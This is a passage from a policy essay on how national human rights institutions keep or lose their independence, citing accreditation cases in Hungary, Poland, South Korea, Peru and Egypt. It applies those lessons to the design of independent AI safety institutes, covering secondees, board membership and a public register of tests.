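*AI companies* raise the same problem as the Indian police. An engineer on loan from a developer has a conflict of interest when testing that developer's model. Testing a competitor's model creates another conflict, since the engineer's employer would gain from a bad result and from any secrets the engineer brought back. Engineers on loan from a developer should therefore not test any developer's models. A developer can still send engineers to explain how its own model works, as long as the institute treats them as witnesses.

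The victims' reluctance to complain has a parallel here, too. An employee of an AI company who wants to report that managers hid a dangerous test result will be less likely to contact an institute if a colleague from the same company works there and is due back in six months.

### When expertise is scarce

Excluding secondees leaves the institute with fewer experts to choose from. Perhaps a few dozen people in a country can judge whether a model's instructions would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and many of them may work for the state or for a developer. If the institute turns them all away, it could miss a danger that a conflicted expert would have found, which would leave the public no safer than if a tester had found the danger and kept quiet.

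The institute can solve part of this problem by using the committee's distinction between hiring people and borrowing them. It can offer specialists three- or four-year contracts on condition that they resign from their old employer. Many will refuse if the pay is much lower. The committee usually compares salaries with those elsewhere in the public service, but that standard may be too low for people whom AI companies also want to hire, so the institute needs the freedom to pay more for a limited number of posts.

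Some specialists, particularly those from the intelligence agencies, will still be available only on loan. The law could allow secondments when the institute has advertised a post and found nobody suitable. The clause might read: "A person on secondment shall not manage staff, decide what to publish, or examine the products or conduct of the lending employer." It should also limit each secondment to a year and require the institute to publish how many secondees it has and, where security permits, who lent them. The ban on company secondees in testing should have no exceptions, because their conflict of interest extends to the whole industry.

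AI tests are easier to check than police investigations, because a second tester can often repeat an attack on a model and compare the results, while a frightened witness may give an honest account only once. An institute that has to rely on a secondee should therefore have someone without ties to the secondee's regular employer repeat a sample of the work. Repeating tests is better at catching false results than at revealing that the secondee never tried the most revealing test, so an independent employee should also approve the test plan.

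### Who belongs on a plural AI board

The board of an AI institute needs a different mix of people from a human rights commission, but for the same reasons. It needs computer scientists and security specialists to judge the technical work, and someone who understands the sciences where AI could do serious damage, such as biology. Former auditors and safety regulators know how a powerful industry responds to inspection. Lawyers who have worked on privacy and discrimination cases would notice other problems.

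The board should also include people who live with the effects of AI. Trade unionists may hear early about software that monitors employees, and consumer and children's organisations hear from families harmed by a chatbot. Disabled people and members of minorities may know of failures that standard tests miss. All of them should serve as individuals, like human rights commissioners.

AI boards need both experts who worry mainly about systems that could escape human control and experts who care more about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. The Paris Principles refer to this kind of variety only indirectly, when they mention philosophical currents. A board drawn entirely from one camp would probably neglect the other's subjects, even if its members differed in gender, ethnicity and profession.

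A board of 11 might have four technical specialists, three members from law, auditing and safety regulation, and four who know how AI affects workers, consumers and minorities. A decision would need six votes, so no group could decide alone. The board would set priorities, question the director and defend the institute's right to publish, but it would not run the tests. A trade unionist on the board might be unable to judge a cybersecurity test and might defer to the specialists on it, but could still ask why the institute had examined ten chatbots and no recruitment software.

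The staff should be varied too. The institute should publish figures for gender at each level of seniority, to answer the question the Indian commission left open. It should also publish where its testers used to work. If 30 of its 40 testers came from the same two companies, they might share those companies' assumptions about which risks are serious, even if they had all sold their stock.

### Seats, votes or a hearing for industry

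Companies have a reasonable case for a seat on the board. They know the technology best, and a board without them might demand tests that are impossible or pointless. An institute that depends on voluntary access might also hope that a seat would make companies more willing to hand over their models.

The company's representative should not have a vote, for the same reason that officials should not have one on a human rights commission. A seat without a vote would follow the letter of the committee's rule for officials, but it would still be risky, because the representative could learn about test plans in advance and hear confidential information about competitors. If the representative had to leave for every sensitive item, they would miss most of the meeting.

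The institute only needs to hear industry's views, which it could do through a committee that meets a few times a year, comments on draft testing methods and publishes its minutes. The committee should include small developers, as well as hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI, because their interests often differ from those of the largest companies. For example, a hospital that has bought a faulty system wants the institute to find the fault.

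Officials could have one or two advisory seats on the board, since the institute needs to know what ministries plan to buy and regulate. They should leave the meeting before the board decides what to examine or publish. Members of parliament should have no seats, because they can question the director in public committee hearings. If a company offers access to its models only in return for a seat, the board should refuse and tell parliament, which can decide whether to make access compulsory.

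## Why do some bodies fall silent although their rules are sound?

An oversight body can have a good statute, a director with secure tenure, enough money and its own staff, and still avoid the subjects its government least wants to discuss. Rules on appointments and budgets cannot make a commissioner criticise a minister. The accreditation committee therefore examines what institutions do as well as the laws that govern them.

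### How the committee judges conduct

The committee assesses compliance with the Paris Principles "in law and in practice". In its 2023 comments on Tanzania's commission, GANHRI said that institutions must promote human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law in all circumstances. When serious violations are imminent, it expects them to act with "vigilance and independence". Institutions should therefore say more in an emergency, even though speaking out is most dangerous then.

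The committee looks at what an institution says publicly, which cases it chooses and how quickly it acts. The choice of cases matters because an institution can publish constantly and still keep to safe subjects. The committee also expects institutions to follow up their recommendations and to publicise what the authorities have or have not done about them.

An institution can fall silent without choosing to. Tanzania's commission must send its annual reports to a minister, who presents them to parliament. In 2023 the commission told the accreditation committee that no report since the 2010/2011 financial year had reached parliament or the public. For those twelve years, Tanzanians could not tell from the annual reports whether the commission was criticising the government or praising it. The committee said it was hard to assess an institution without a current annual report. It still recommended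 A status, accepting the minister's promise to present the overdue reports that May.

### Hungary: many reports, few on sensitive subjects

Hungary's human rights institution is a single ombudsman, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, whom parliament elects. In October 2019 the accreditation committee deferred its review of the office, partly because the commissioner had not "spoken out in a manner that promotes and protects all human rights" (quoted in Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2021). A new commissioner, Ákos Kozma, had more than a year and a half to change this. The accreditation committee recommended a downgrade to B in June 2021 and confirmed the recommendation in March 2022, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Peers from other countries recommend that the Ombudsperson is downgraded*.

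The committee found that Hungary's commissioner had not effectively addressed the rights of ethnic minorities, LGBTI people, refugees and migrants, or threats to the media, civic groups and the courts. He was reluctant to refer cases to the Constitutional Court if he considered them political, and he made little use of international bodies on sensitive issues. The committee also criticised how Hungary selected him, but it treated the silence itself as evidence of a lack of independence and, as in Iraq, did not require proof of interference.

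The office was busy with other work, including children's rights and disability. *Persisting Failure to Step Up for Human Rights* (2025), a paper from the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ), counts 283 reports that the commissioner published between January 2022 and mid-June 2025. None dealt with LGBTQI people or focused on human rights defenders, civic space, media pluralism or judicial independence, and the only one on refugees or migrants concerned the education of children who had fled Ukraine. The commissioner is one of the few people who can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law without being a victim of it, but he made no such request from 2022 to 2024. TASZ campaigns on many of these subjects, so it is hardly a neutral judge of what the commissioner should have covered, but the reports are public and anyone can check the count.

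Neither Kozma's character nor the office's position fully explains the silence. The committee had made the same complaint about his predecessor, and TASZ praises the deputy commissioner for national minorities, who worked in the same office under the same government. She took up the case of Roma children who had no bus to an integrated school and organised a conference on hate crimes that covered groups outside her formal remit. Her work received little publicity, which may be one reason she could do it.

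Hungary also merged two other watchdogs into the commissioner's office, the police complaints board in 2020 and the equality authority in 2021. TASZ reports that discrimination cases and police complaints then fell sharply. Merging an active body into a cautious one can thus lead to silence on more subjects, even though every function still exists in law.

A new government took office in 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned that its plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. Those plans test the independence of the current commissioner, Imre Juhász, because a commissioner who criticised only the previous government would be no more independent than one who had criticised nobody.

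### Poland: a commissioner who kept criticising

Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, like Hungary's, is one person chosen by parliament. The accreditation committee criticised both countries' selection rules, which did not require anyone to advertise the post. The Polish commissioner also told the committee that the budget was too small for the full mandate, which includes inspecting places of detention.

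The Polish office nevertheless kept criticising a hostile government. In 2023 GANHRI's committee recommended that the office keep its A status and acknowledged that it had carried out its mandate effectively "despite the challenging context in which it operates". The commissioner had reported difficulty getting parts of the government to engage with the office's recommendations. The committee did not explain why the Polish commissioner kept speaking out when Hungary's did not.

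One likely reason is that the government could not easily choose a successor alone. The Polish constitution requires both chambers of parliament to agree on a commissioner, and the opposition controlled the upper chamber for part of this period. In Hungary, the governing majority was large enough to elect a commissioner without the opposition's support. Polish law also kept a commissioner in office after the five-year term until a successor took over, so the office could keep speaking out during a deadlock in parliament. The Constitutional Tribunal struck down that rule in April 2021, with effect from July, and the committee later asked for a new law to prevent a vacancy.

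Publicity may have helped too. The commissioner told the committee that the media covered potential candidates widely and that voluntary organisations took an active part in the debate, although no law required it. A candidate with a record of avoiding controversy would have had to explain it. The commissioners' own courage probably also mattered, but we cannot separate its effect from the other causes by looking at one country. But the comparison with Hungary suggests that the need for cross-party agreement may protect an outspoken office better than a well-drafted advertisement.

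### South Korea: the wrong people to protect

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, and the National Assembly voted to lift it within hours. Two days later Nam Gyu-seon, a member of the National Human Rights Commission, called on it to investigate immediately. Another member, Kim Yong-won, opposed her, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission Faces Calls for Martial Law Investigation*.

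On 10 February 2025, the commission decided against an investigation and adopted a resolution urging the Constitutional Court, which was hearing Yoon's impeachment, to respect his right to a defence. It gave the same advice to other courts and to investigators. Yoon had appointed the commission's chairperson, Ahn Chang-ho, less than three months before declaring martial law (Park 2026, *Rights commission apologizes for recommendation on Yoon's right to defense*). The commission also called for prompt bail for accused military commanders (The Asia Business Daily, *Human Rights Commission*).

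In December 2024, 204 civic groups asked the accreditation committee for a special review of the human rights institution's independence. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Ahn, the institution's head, replied with a letter to the UN human rights office. In it, he questioned the Constitutional Court's ability to rule on Yoon, the president who had appointed him and whom the court was then trying. He cited an opinion poll in which nearly half of Koreans distrusted the court.

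In March 2025 the committee decided to open a special review at its next session, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Asia Pacific NHRIs reviewed at latest SCA session*. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission Forms TF to Prevent Downgrade* reports that the committee's secretariat asked about the suppression of human rights defenders, violations connected with martial law, and complaints left waiting because the commission had gone so long without meetings. The commission set up a team of 11 to respond.

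It was slow on legislation as well. The Asia Business Daily's *National Human Rights Commission Reintroduces Proposal to Express Opinion on Martial Law* reports that in late July 2025 the commission was still discussing its opinion on bills to amend the Martial Law Act when its staff said most of the bills had already been processed. An opinion on those bills would by then have been of little use.

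On 12 October 2026 the commission repealed the resolution and decided to apologise. Six members voted for the apology, four against, and Ahn abstained. Five commissioners read the apology out on the second anniversary of martial law, while Ahn was abroad. They admitted "a grave error" and said the resolution had undermined the commission's independence. Neither Park nor The Korea Times' *Rights watchdog scraps recommendation on Yoon's right to defense, plans apology* (2026) gives the result of the special review or links the apology to it, so the reversal is poor evidence that international scrutiny worked.

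South Korea's appointment rules should have made this outcome less likely. According to GANHRI, the president nominates only four of the 11 commissioners and the chief justice nominates three, so Yoon's own nominees could not have formed a majority of a full commission. But the rules could not ensure that the other commissioners would resist his influence.

Yoon had a right to a fair trial, and Ahn still defends the resolution on that ground. If the commission had also investigated what martial law did to ordinary citizens, its advice to the courts would have looked like even-handed human rights work. Instead it took up the rights of the most powerful people involved and refused to examine everyone else's. The apology shows that a majority of members now recognise this, but they made it when Yoon was out of office and could no longer do them much harm.

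### Peru: an ombudsman who did not reply

On 1 September 2025 the accreditation committee's secretariat received a complaint about Peru's ombudsman from a coalition of 74 organisations. Four days later the secretariat forwarded it to the ombudsman's office, asking for comments within a week, and then sent a reminder. GANHRI records that the office acknowledged neither message. A week is a short time to answer a long complaint, but the office could have asked for more time. In October the committee opened a special review, citing the lack of response as well as the allegations.

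Several allegations concerned the ombudsman's closeness to other parts of the state. In 2024 he chaired the commission that selected members of the National Board of Justice, which appoints judges and prosecutors, and the coalition said the selection lacked transparency. It also criticised his position on an amnesty law for soldiers and police accused of crimes during Peru's internal conflict. It said his office had restricted access to the archives of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which had investigated that conflict, and complained of budget cuts, worse working conditions and too few regional offices.

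Gabriela Mundo of the Due Process of Law Foundation wrote while the review was pending that such silence "is not neutral; it affects credibility". In *When the guarantor fails*, she argues that an institution can lose its relevance through what it avoids saying as well as through what it does. She was right about credibility, but an unanswered email could also reflect disorganisation.

In response to the special review, the ombudsman's office said it had challenged the amnesty law's constitutionality and had kept the archives open except for cases under investigation. It denied dismissing any staff since 2023, saying it had only ended temporary contracts, and suggested that some organisations had acted in bad faith. The challenge to the amnesty law was its best answer, because outsiders can check a court filing. The denial about dismissals was much weaker, since an office can get rid of a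 critical employee by letting a temporary contract lapse.

In April 2026 the committee recommended that the ombudsman's office keep its A status and closed the matter "at this time", noting that the next full review was due in 2027. It had asked why the office was making fewer public statements, but GANHRI's summary of the responses records no specific answer. The committee ended by warning that in a national emergency an institution should show "a heightened level of vigilance and independence", including by making timely public statements. It mentioned setbacks in legislation and the recent crisis around Peru's election. The warning suggests that the committee was not fully satisfied with the office's conduct.

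### Who decides what a body should have said?

When reviewers decide that an office should have reported on a subject it left out, their judgement is partly political. A Hungarian minister could object that the committee simply wanted the commissioner to oppose government policy on migration and sexual minorities, which voters had supported. The committee could reply that human rights treaties bind a government however many votes it wins. But treaties do not settle every dispute, such as those over the legal recognition of gender, and an office with limited staff has to leave some subjects out.

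The committee's decisions leave unclear how much silence it will tolerate. In 2023 it told Tanzania's commission to do more about violence and discrimination against sexual minorities, but still recommended A status. The Hungarian commissioner avoided many more subjects, which may explain the harsher decision. But a government that dislikes the committee could just as easily attribute the difference to politics.

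Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking a body to explain its position instead of asking it to take a particular one. In November 2024 Háttér Society, a Hungarian LGBTQI organisation, sent the commissioner a list of eight submissions that he had not answered on their merits. One, about legal gender recognition, had come with a petition signed by 100,000 people. According to TASZ, the organisation had still received no reply to its letter by June 2025. A reviewer does not need a view on gender recognition to conclude that the commissioner should have replied, even if only to explain why he disagreed.

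Reviewers can also compare how a body handles similar cases. The Hungarian commissioner helped people fleeing Ukraine and described this work in his annual reports, which did not address the systemic problems of refugees from other countries. He evidently had the power and expertise to deal with refugees. The main difference between the two cases is political, because the government's treatment of the other refugees was far more controversial. A long series of omissions on the subjects most awkward for the government needs an explanation, although a single omission proves nothing.

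The weakness of this approach is that a cautious institution could learn to answer every letter politely and produce a bland report on every sensitive subject. Someone would still have to judge whether the work was any good, and people with different politics would sometimes disagree, but they would at least have a published text to argue about.

### Making silence visible in an AI institute

An AI institute will sometimes have good reasons to stay silent, such as an unfinished test or a result that would help an attacker. But outsiders who hear nothing about a model cannot tell whether the institute found no danger, withheld what it found, or never tested it. The law should require the institute to publish enough for them to tell which.

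The most useful tool would be a public register of tests done and not done, updated every three months. It should include systems the institute considered but decided not to examine, as in these invented entries:

| System | Risk | Status | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's newest model | Help with cyberattacks | Tested | Report due on 12 March |
| Company B's newest model | Help with cyberattacks | Not tested | Developer refused access |
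| Welfare ministry's fraud detector | False accusations | Not tested | Board gave priority to medical systems |
| Army's planning software | Errors in choosing targets | Tested, findings withheld | Security order, to be reconsidered on 1 June |

A single entry would rarely prove anything, but if the institute found a reason to postpone every test of a government system for three years, a journalist could quickly spot the pattern. Researchers could compare Hungary's reports with the subjects the commissioner ignored because both were public, but that comparison would be impossible for an institute that published only its completed tests.

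The register also needs deadlines. The law could require the institute to publish its findings within 60 days of completing a test, or publish its reasons for delay. The institute could still postpone publication by never declaring a test complete, so the register should give each test's start date and expected end date.

Like ministers, the institute should have to justify secrecy in writing. When it withholds a finding, it should record its reasons, who made the decision and anyone who asked for it, including ministers and companies. If publishing the reasons would be dangerous, the institute could publish the number of withheld findings and give the full record to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. Each decision should expire after, say, six months unless an official renews it with a new written justification, so that embarrassing results are less likely to stay secret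 out of habit.

The institute should also have to answer outside requests. If a trade union or a group of researchers asks it to examine a system, it should be free to refuse, but it should reply within a fixed period and publish both the request and its answer. It could answer similar requests together to avoid being overwhelmed by identical letters. When the board votes on a contested request, it should publish the decision, the votes and any dissenting opinions. In South Korea, the published vote and Ahn's written opinion show that the commission was divided and where its chairperson stood.

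The institute should also publish whether developers follow its recommendations, such as those to fix a dangerous fault. The accreditation committee expects human rights institutions to do the same with governments. The institute can keep details of an unrepaired fault secret until the danger has passed.

In an emergency, the usual deadlines are too long. Suppose an AI system shuts down part of a hospital network and the health ministry blames a software update. The institute should issue a statement within about three days, even if it can say only what it is examining, what access it has and when it will report next. It should not guess at the cause. The statement would commit the institute to an inquiry before anyone had time to dissuade it.

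Companies may object that a list of untested systems would unfairly suggest that the systems are dangerous. The register should therefore state that an untested system may be safe, and let its developer add a short response. Security officials have a more serious objection, which is that the list could show attackers where nobody has looked for weaknesses. For sensitive systems, the institute could name only the broad type of risk and delay the entry for a few months, but it should still list them.

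The institute might respond to the register by filling the gaps with superficial tests. It should therefore publish how many days specialists spent on each test and what kind of access they had. Readers could then tell whether a test was an afternoon with a chatbot's public version or a month with the developer's unreleased model.

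## Does accreditation make institutions more independent?

Researchers comparing countries have found that human rights institutions with stronger legal safeguards tend to get better results. It is much less certain that the safeguards cause those results, or that accreditation produces the safeguards. A government that tolerates criticism is more likely to write strong safeguards into law, and it would probably not interfere with its institution even if the safeguards were weak.

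### What the comparisons found

In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, Linos and Pegram (2017) combined statistics with case studies and concluded that formal safeguards contribute greatly to an institution's effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and countries in political transition. The finding held when they used a different cutoff between democracies and autocracies. They found the power to handle complaints particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad support.

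The study included Peru's ombudsman. Pegram had earlier written about its "transformative role" and its work in hostile times between 1996 and 2001. In 2025 the same office failed to answer the accreditation committee's messages, so a good start under a good law evidently does not guarantee that an office will keep performing well.

Other researchers have used torture as their measure, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the institution. Welch analysed 153 countries between 1981 and 2007. Among countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, those with a human rights institution were substantially less likely to be among the worst offenders. Welch's explanation was that torturers usually work in secret, and that an institution can give courts and campaigners the information they need to enforce the treaty.

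That study recorded only whether a country had an institution. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutional Variation in National Human Rights Institutions (NHRIs)* (Welch, DeMeritt and Conrad, 2021) coded how institutions differ, using their annual reports and websites as well as national constitutions and laws. Countries had less state torture if their institution could publish its findings, and also if it could punish offenders. The publication result is more encouraging for AI safety institutes, since most of them cannot punish anyone.

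Lacatus and Carraro (2023), in *National human rights institutions*, scored the rules on independence in 187 countries, using data for 2014. They gave one to four points on each of four questions: where the money comes from, whether officials take part in decisions, who appoints the leaders, and to whom the institution reports. They counted 9 to 15 points as medium or high independence; 114 institutions scored in that range, and 14 scored the full 16. The minimum score of 4 went to 53 countries, but one point on a question means "non-applicable", so this group probably includes countries that had no institution.

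Thirteen of the 14 top scorers were in Europe. The other was Rwanda's commission. GANHRI noted in 2026 that the commission's officials fall under a clearance rule for everyone in public office. A score based on four features of an institution's design can easily miss such a restriction.

Lacatus and Carraro also surveyed 24 institutions in Asia and the Pacific about how independently they worked in practice. The ten that replied generally considered themselves largely or completely independent of government, although most institutions in the region had only medium scores for their rules. Lacatus and Carraro attribute the difference partly to leaders with integrity who had built working relationships with both government and civil society.

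The survey was anonymous, and some respondents complained about their budgets or about a president who chose the commissioners, so the replies were not simply promotional. But staff have motives for believing in their own independence, and 14 institutions did not answer. Two respondents mentioned fears of reprisals against institutions that speak out. Ten replies are too few to show that practice is usually better than the rules, but they suggest that a weak law does not necessarily make an institution passive.

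### Why good laws and good conduct may go together anyway

Suppose ten governments tolerate criticism and ten do not. The tolerant governments write strong laws for their human rights institutions, and the others write weak ones. Institutions in the tolerant countries will publish more critical reports, and a researcher will find a strong association between strong laws and critical reporting, even if none of the laws has ever restrained a minister. The torture studies have a similar problem, because a government whose police rarely torture people has less to lose by letting an institution publish what it finds in prisons.

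Linos and Pegram adjusted for democracy, income, trade and armed conflict, but no standard data set measures how willing a government is to tolerate criticism. Tolerance is a less likely explanation for their result in authoritarian countries, where few governments welcome critics. Still, some authoritarian governments tolerate more criticism than others, and the more tolerant ones may write better laws.

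The European Union's conditions for joining are another possible cause. Lacatus (2018), in *Explaining institutional strength*, examined 50 states in Europe and its neighbourhood and found that these conditions were the strongest predictor of a human rights institution gaining strength. A country that wants to join must also reform its courts and police, so its human rights record could improve for reasons largely unrelated to the institution.

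The EU result suggests that outside pressure can change a law, but accreditation offers a much smaller reward than EU membership. The pressure may also fade once a government has received the reward. Hungary, one of the two countries Lacatus examined in detail, had been in the EU for 17 years when the committee first recommended downgrading its commissioner.

The history of the Paris Principles offers some evidence that an international standard can influence the laws governments write. National human rights institutions spread quickly after the UN endorsed the Principles in 1993. Linos and Pegram (2016) found in *Architects of Their Own Making* that the later institutions had just as many safeguards as the earlier ones. We would expect the later laws to be weaker if governments had been carelessly following a fashion. But a government that wants an institution for show can also copy good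 clauses, especially if it does not expect to obey them.

### How a grade could change a government's behaviour

Accreditation could work through *reputation*. In 2024 the committee disclosed that Egyptian authorities had approached its members about the Egyptian council's accreditation through the diplomatic representations of the members' own countries. The government evidently cares about the grade. But a government that wants an A has a reason to get it in the easiest way, which may be to lobby or make a promise instead of reforming.

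*Speaking rights at the UN* benefit the institution more than the government. An institution that can address the Human Rights Council gets foreign attention, and one respondent to Lacatus and Carraro's survey named international pressure as the main deterrent to reprisals. But institutions can also take part without speaking, by submitting written information, as 20 of the 24 in Asia and the Pacific did during the round of UN country reviews that ended in February 2022. The threat of losing the right to speak puts pressure on the institution, but only the state can amend the law, and a government that dislikes its institution may welcome the loss.

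A threatened downgrade can also help domestic reformers, as it did in Germany and Australia. An attorney-general or a group of legislators who already want a better law can use the deadline to get it onto a crowded agenda. This seems the most convincing of the three routes, but it needs reformers with some power, and countries that have them usually don't have the worst institutions.

Institutions respond to the incentive too. Egypt's National Council for Human Rights (NCHR) says its efforts to keep its A status included preparing detailed technical reports in answer to the committee's observations. Such work may lead an institution to correct real faults, or it may only make it better at answering questions.

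### How to tell cause from coincidence

Regular reviews fall due whether or not the government wants reform, so their timing offers one way to test whether accreditation matters. If it does, parliaments should amend the laws on their institutions more often around a review than in the middle of the cycle. Researchers would have to count from the date the review was originally due, because a deferral often depends on what is happening in the country.

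The content of a reform is also evidence of what caused it. If the committee criticises how members are appointed and parliament then changes the appointment clause, as Australia's did, the review is a more likely cause than general enthusiasm for human rights. Records of cabinet discussions would be better evidence still, since ministers often cite foreign opinion in public to justify what they already planned to do.

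To test whether the new laws changed institutions' behaviour, researchers would need a measure other than the committee's grade, which already reflects the law. They could count an institution's reports on subjects awkward for the government before and after a reform, and compare the change with any in similar countries that did not reform their laws. Without such a comparison, the evidence that accreditation changes statutes is stronger than the evidence that it changes behaviour.

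### Egypt: an A for a draft law

All of this assumes that the reviewers apply the standard properly. Their treatment of Egypt's council is the most serious reason to doubt that they do. The council first received an A in October 2006, according to Committee for Justice's *NCHR Evaluation Report 2024* (2024). The reviewers recommended a downgrade to B in October 2024.

The committee's reasons in 2024 covered both law and conduct. Politicians sat on the council's decision-making body, and the council defended their presence as reflecting Egypt's pluralism. GANHRI recorded that in 2023 the council had mentioned planned amendments to its law, but that there had been no apparent progress since. It also noted that a former member, a human rights defender, was still being prosecuted. The council replied that the case was unrelated to her work there. On conduct, GANHRI concluded that the council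 had not effectively engaged with or publicly addressed all human rights issues, including allegations of torture, arrests of protesters and extrajudicial killings.

Three organisations welcomed the recommendation to downgrade Egypt's National Council for Human Rights and called it a chance to restructure the council (Committee for Justice, *Welcoming the Downgrade of Egypt’s National Council for Human Rights*). A year later, in October 2025, the accreditation committee decided that the council should keep its A status.

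In GANHRI's accounts of the two reviews, the council described its work by listing the same subjects in the same order, from physical integrity and the enforcement of judgments to labour rights and public services. In 2024 the committee said the information was insufficient to show that the council was carrying out its full mandate independently. GANHRI reports that in 2025 the committee noted the council's response and recommended that it "continue to strengthen its efforts".

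The 2025 account does include a new claim by the council, that it had called for a moratorium on the death penalty in June 2025, when the UN adopted the results of its review of Egypt. MENA Rights Group and its partners replied that they could find no clear, accessible public statement to that effect. If they are right, the committee accepted a claim it could easily have checked.

The other new element was the draft law, which, according to NCHR, would have barred political representatives and executive officials from the council's decision-making body, allowed unannounced visits to all places of detention, and required a two-thirds vote to remove a member. These provisions answered several of the committee's objections well. However, the draft left the criteria for selecting members to later regulations and did not require anyone to advertise vacancies, so the council would have fallen short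 of the standard on appointments even if parliament had passed the draft at once. GANHRI noted the lack of advertising but took into consideration the council's "ongoing advocacy" for a better process.

### Was the draft confidential?

Eight organisations, including the Egyptian Front for Human Rights and the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies, objected in *Civil Society Organizations Question GANHRI’s Continued “A Status” Accreditation* that the decision to keep the council's A status relied heavily on confidential draft amendments. They said the council had never made the drafts public or consulted independent groups about them. They asked GANHRI to publish its full reasoning and evidence.

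The council, by contrast, says it spent ten months consulting parliamentary committees, the justice ministry, political parties and others, and that experts from the UN human rights office contributed in July 2025. It held a meeting with civil society that September, in cooperation with the EU, and published a summary of the main amendments in mid-October. If the critics meant that nobody outside the government knew what the draft contained, they were wrong. But a summary is no substitute for the text. The council's report of the meeting, NCHR (2025), names only council members and a former assistant foreign minister as speakers, and does not identify any independent organisation that took part.

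The critics also said that nothing observable had changed since the earlier reviews. Their best figures are on prisons, where they counted ten visits by the council in 2022, two in 2023 and none in the first quarter of 2024. These figures support the committee's 2024 criticism, but they stop too early to show whether the council had improved by October 2025. One council member, Alaa Shalaby, said in September 2025 that over the previous three months the council had "regained its capacity" to address key issues. He may have been right, but three months of better work just before a review is weak evidence of lasting change.

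The council's president, Mahmoud Karem, said in December 2025 that it was completely independent and that no state body had interfered (Essam El-Din, 2025, *Human rights report seeks reforms*). The council does sometimes raise uncomfortable subjects. One of its reports expressed concern about prolonged pretrial detention and deaths in custody, and called for stronger supervision by judges (Ahram Online, *New NCHR report flags Egypt rights progress, persistent structural challenges*).

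Egypt's government treated the A status as praise for itself. Ahram Online's *Egypt praises National Council for Human Rights maintaining “A” status* (2025) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the decision recognised the state's progress under President Abdel-Fattah El-Sisi. The ministry described the grade as one of a series of successes, including Egypt's election to the UN Human Rights Council. The committee had assessed the national council, not the government's human rights record, but few people who hear such a statement will know that.

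### What happened to the promise

After the decision, NCHR (2025) expected parliament to finish discussing the amendments by the end of the year. In March 2026, parliament instead appointed a new 25-member council under the existing law (Napolion, 2026, *Parliament approves new lineup for Human Rights Council*). Its vice-chair, Mohamed Anwar El-Sadat, founded and leads a political party (Egypt Today, 2026, *Egypt’s president approves new National Human Rights Council composition*). Leading a party does not make him an ally of the government, but the committee had objected to party members on the council, and five months earlier it had given credit for a draft meant to keep political representatives out.

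In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives was still discussing an amending bill, and the council had not yet sent its formal opinion, according to NCHR (2026). A new House had taken over by then, which may explain some of the delay. فيتو reported in August that the bill would bar party members from the council and give the national federation of civil associations a part in nominating members. The bill would also require the House's approval for foreign grants, the rule that the 2025 draft would have abolished.

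The committee can defend keeping the A on practical grounds, since the council could not pass the law itself and a downgrade during negotiations might have discouraged the legislators who were helping it. But the grade is supposed to describe compliance, and in October 2025 the law that had contributed to the recommendation of a B had not changed. Keeping the A also removed the deadline that had produced the draft. The clause on foreign money may be weaker because the pressure then eased, although a change of parliament could also explain it.

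### Weaknesses of the review itself

The approach to committee members in 2024 shows a risk of peer review, because it put pressure on the reviewers' own independence while they were assessing another institution's. A call from their own foreign ministry is harder for reviewers to ignore than a letter from Cairo. The committee disclosed the approach and recommended a B anyway, so the lobbying failed that year, and no evidence connects it with the A in 2025.

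Peers may also be too lenient, because most of them have themselves waited for a parliament to pass a promised bill. Suspicions of leniency predate the Egyptian dispute. Linos and Pegram cite a 2016 objection by the human rights organisation Alkarama, when Qatar's committee kept its A status despite what Alkarama called a lack of independence from the executive.

Because the committee relies on documents and interviews, it favours institutions that write well. In Egypt's case, the reviewers would have learned more from visiting a prison or sampling complaint files than from another list of subjects. They could have asked for 20 complaints about torture, with names removed, and checked what the council did with each. This would take more time than the committee now has, and the reviewers would need to choose the cases themselves, since an institution could otherwise send its 20 best.

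Having only two grades makes the committee's decision harder. The system dropped its "A(reserved)" grade in 2010 and its C grade in 2017. An A now has to cover both Norway's institution and Egypt's. Most accredited institutions hold an A, so readers can learn little about any of them from the grade alone. The committee must also either take away an institution's speaking rights or give it the same grade as the best. An A with published conditions and a deadline for meeting them would have described Egypt's position in 2025 far more accurately. More grades would bring more disputes over borderline cases, but those disputes would matter less because an institution would lose less with each step down.

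Slow sanctions weaken the threat that accreditation is supposed to rely on. Egypt's council has kept its A status through years of deferrals and a recommended downgrade, and India's commission has benefited from similar delays. A minister who expects the process to outlast the current parliament has little reason to hurry. The committee could still give legislators time to pass a bill, but set a date after which it no longer accepts promises of reform. MENA Rights Group and its partners asked for roughly this in January 2026, urging GANHRI to consider a special review that year if the Egyptian reforms had not become law.

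## How independent are today's AI safety institutes?

Britain and the United States have each given the job of testing advanced AI to a unit inside a ministry. Neither unit has a founding statute, a director with a protected term or a legal right to examine a model. The European Union's AI Office has strong powers over developers, but it is part of the European Commission and answers to its leaders. Each of the three bodies is therefore only as independent as its political superiors allow, though this does not prove that any of them is timid. The British and American units were both renamed in 2025, which gives some idea of how much independence they have.

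### Britain: a unit that ministers can move

The British institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers made it the AI Safety Institute that November without an Act of Parliament. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged the science ministry that housed it with the business department (*Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, Civil Service World, 2026). *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that two months later ministers admitted parts of the old ministry still had no department to move to. At the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the abolished ministry, which is harmless in itself. But a body with its own statute would have kept its remit and legal identity whatever happened to its ministry.

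No statute sets out how the institute's leaders are chosen, how long they serve or why they may be dismissed. Its directors have the ordinary protections of civil servants, but these do more to keep them employed than to keep them in their posts. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office, the prime minister and the AI minister jointly announced Jade Leung as the new vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She may be an excellent choice for both jobs, but she now helps to lead a testing body that should be able to contradict the government she advises.

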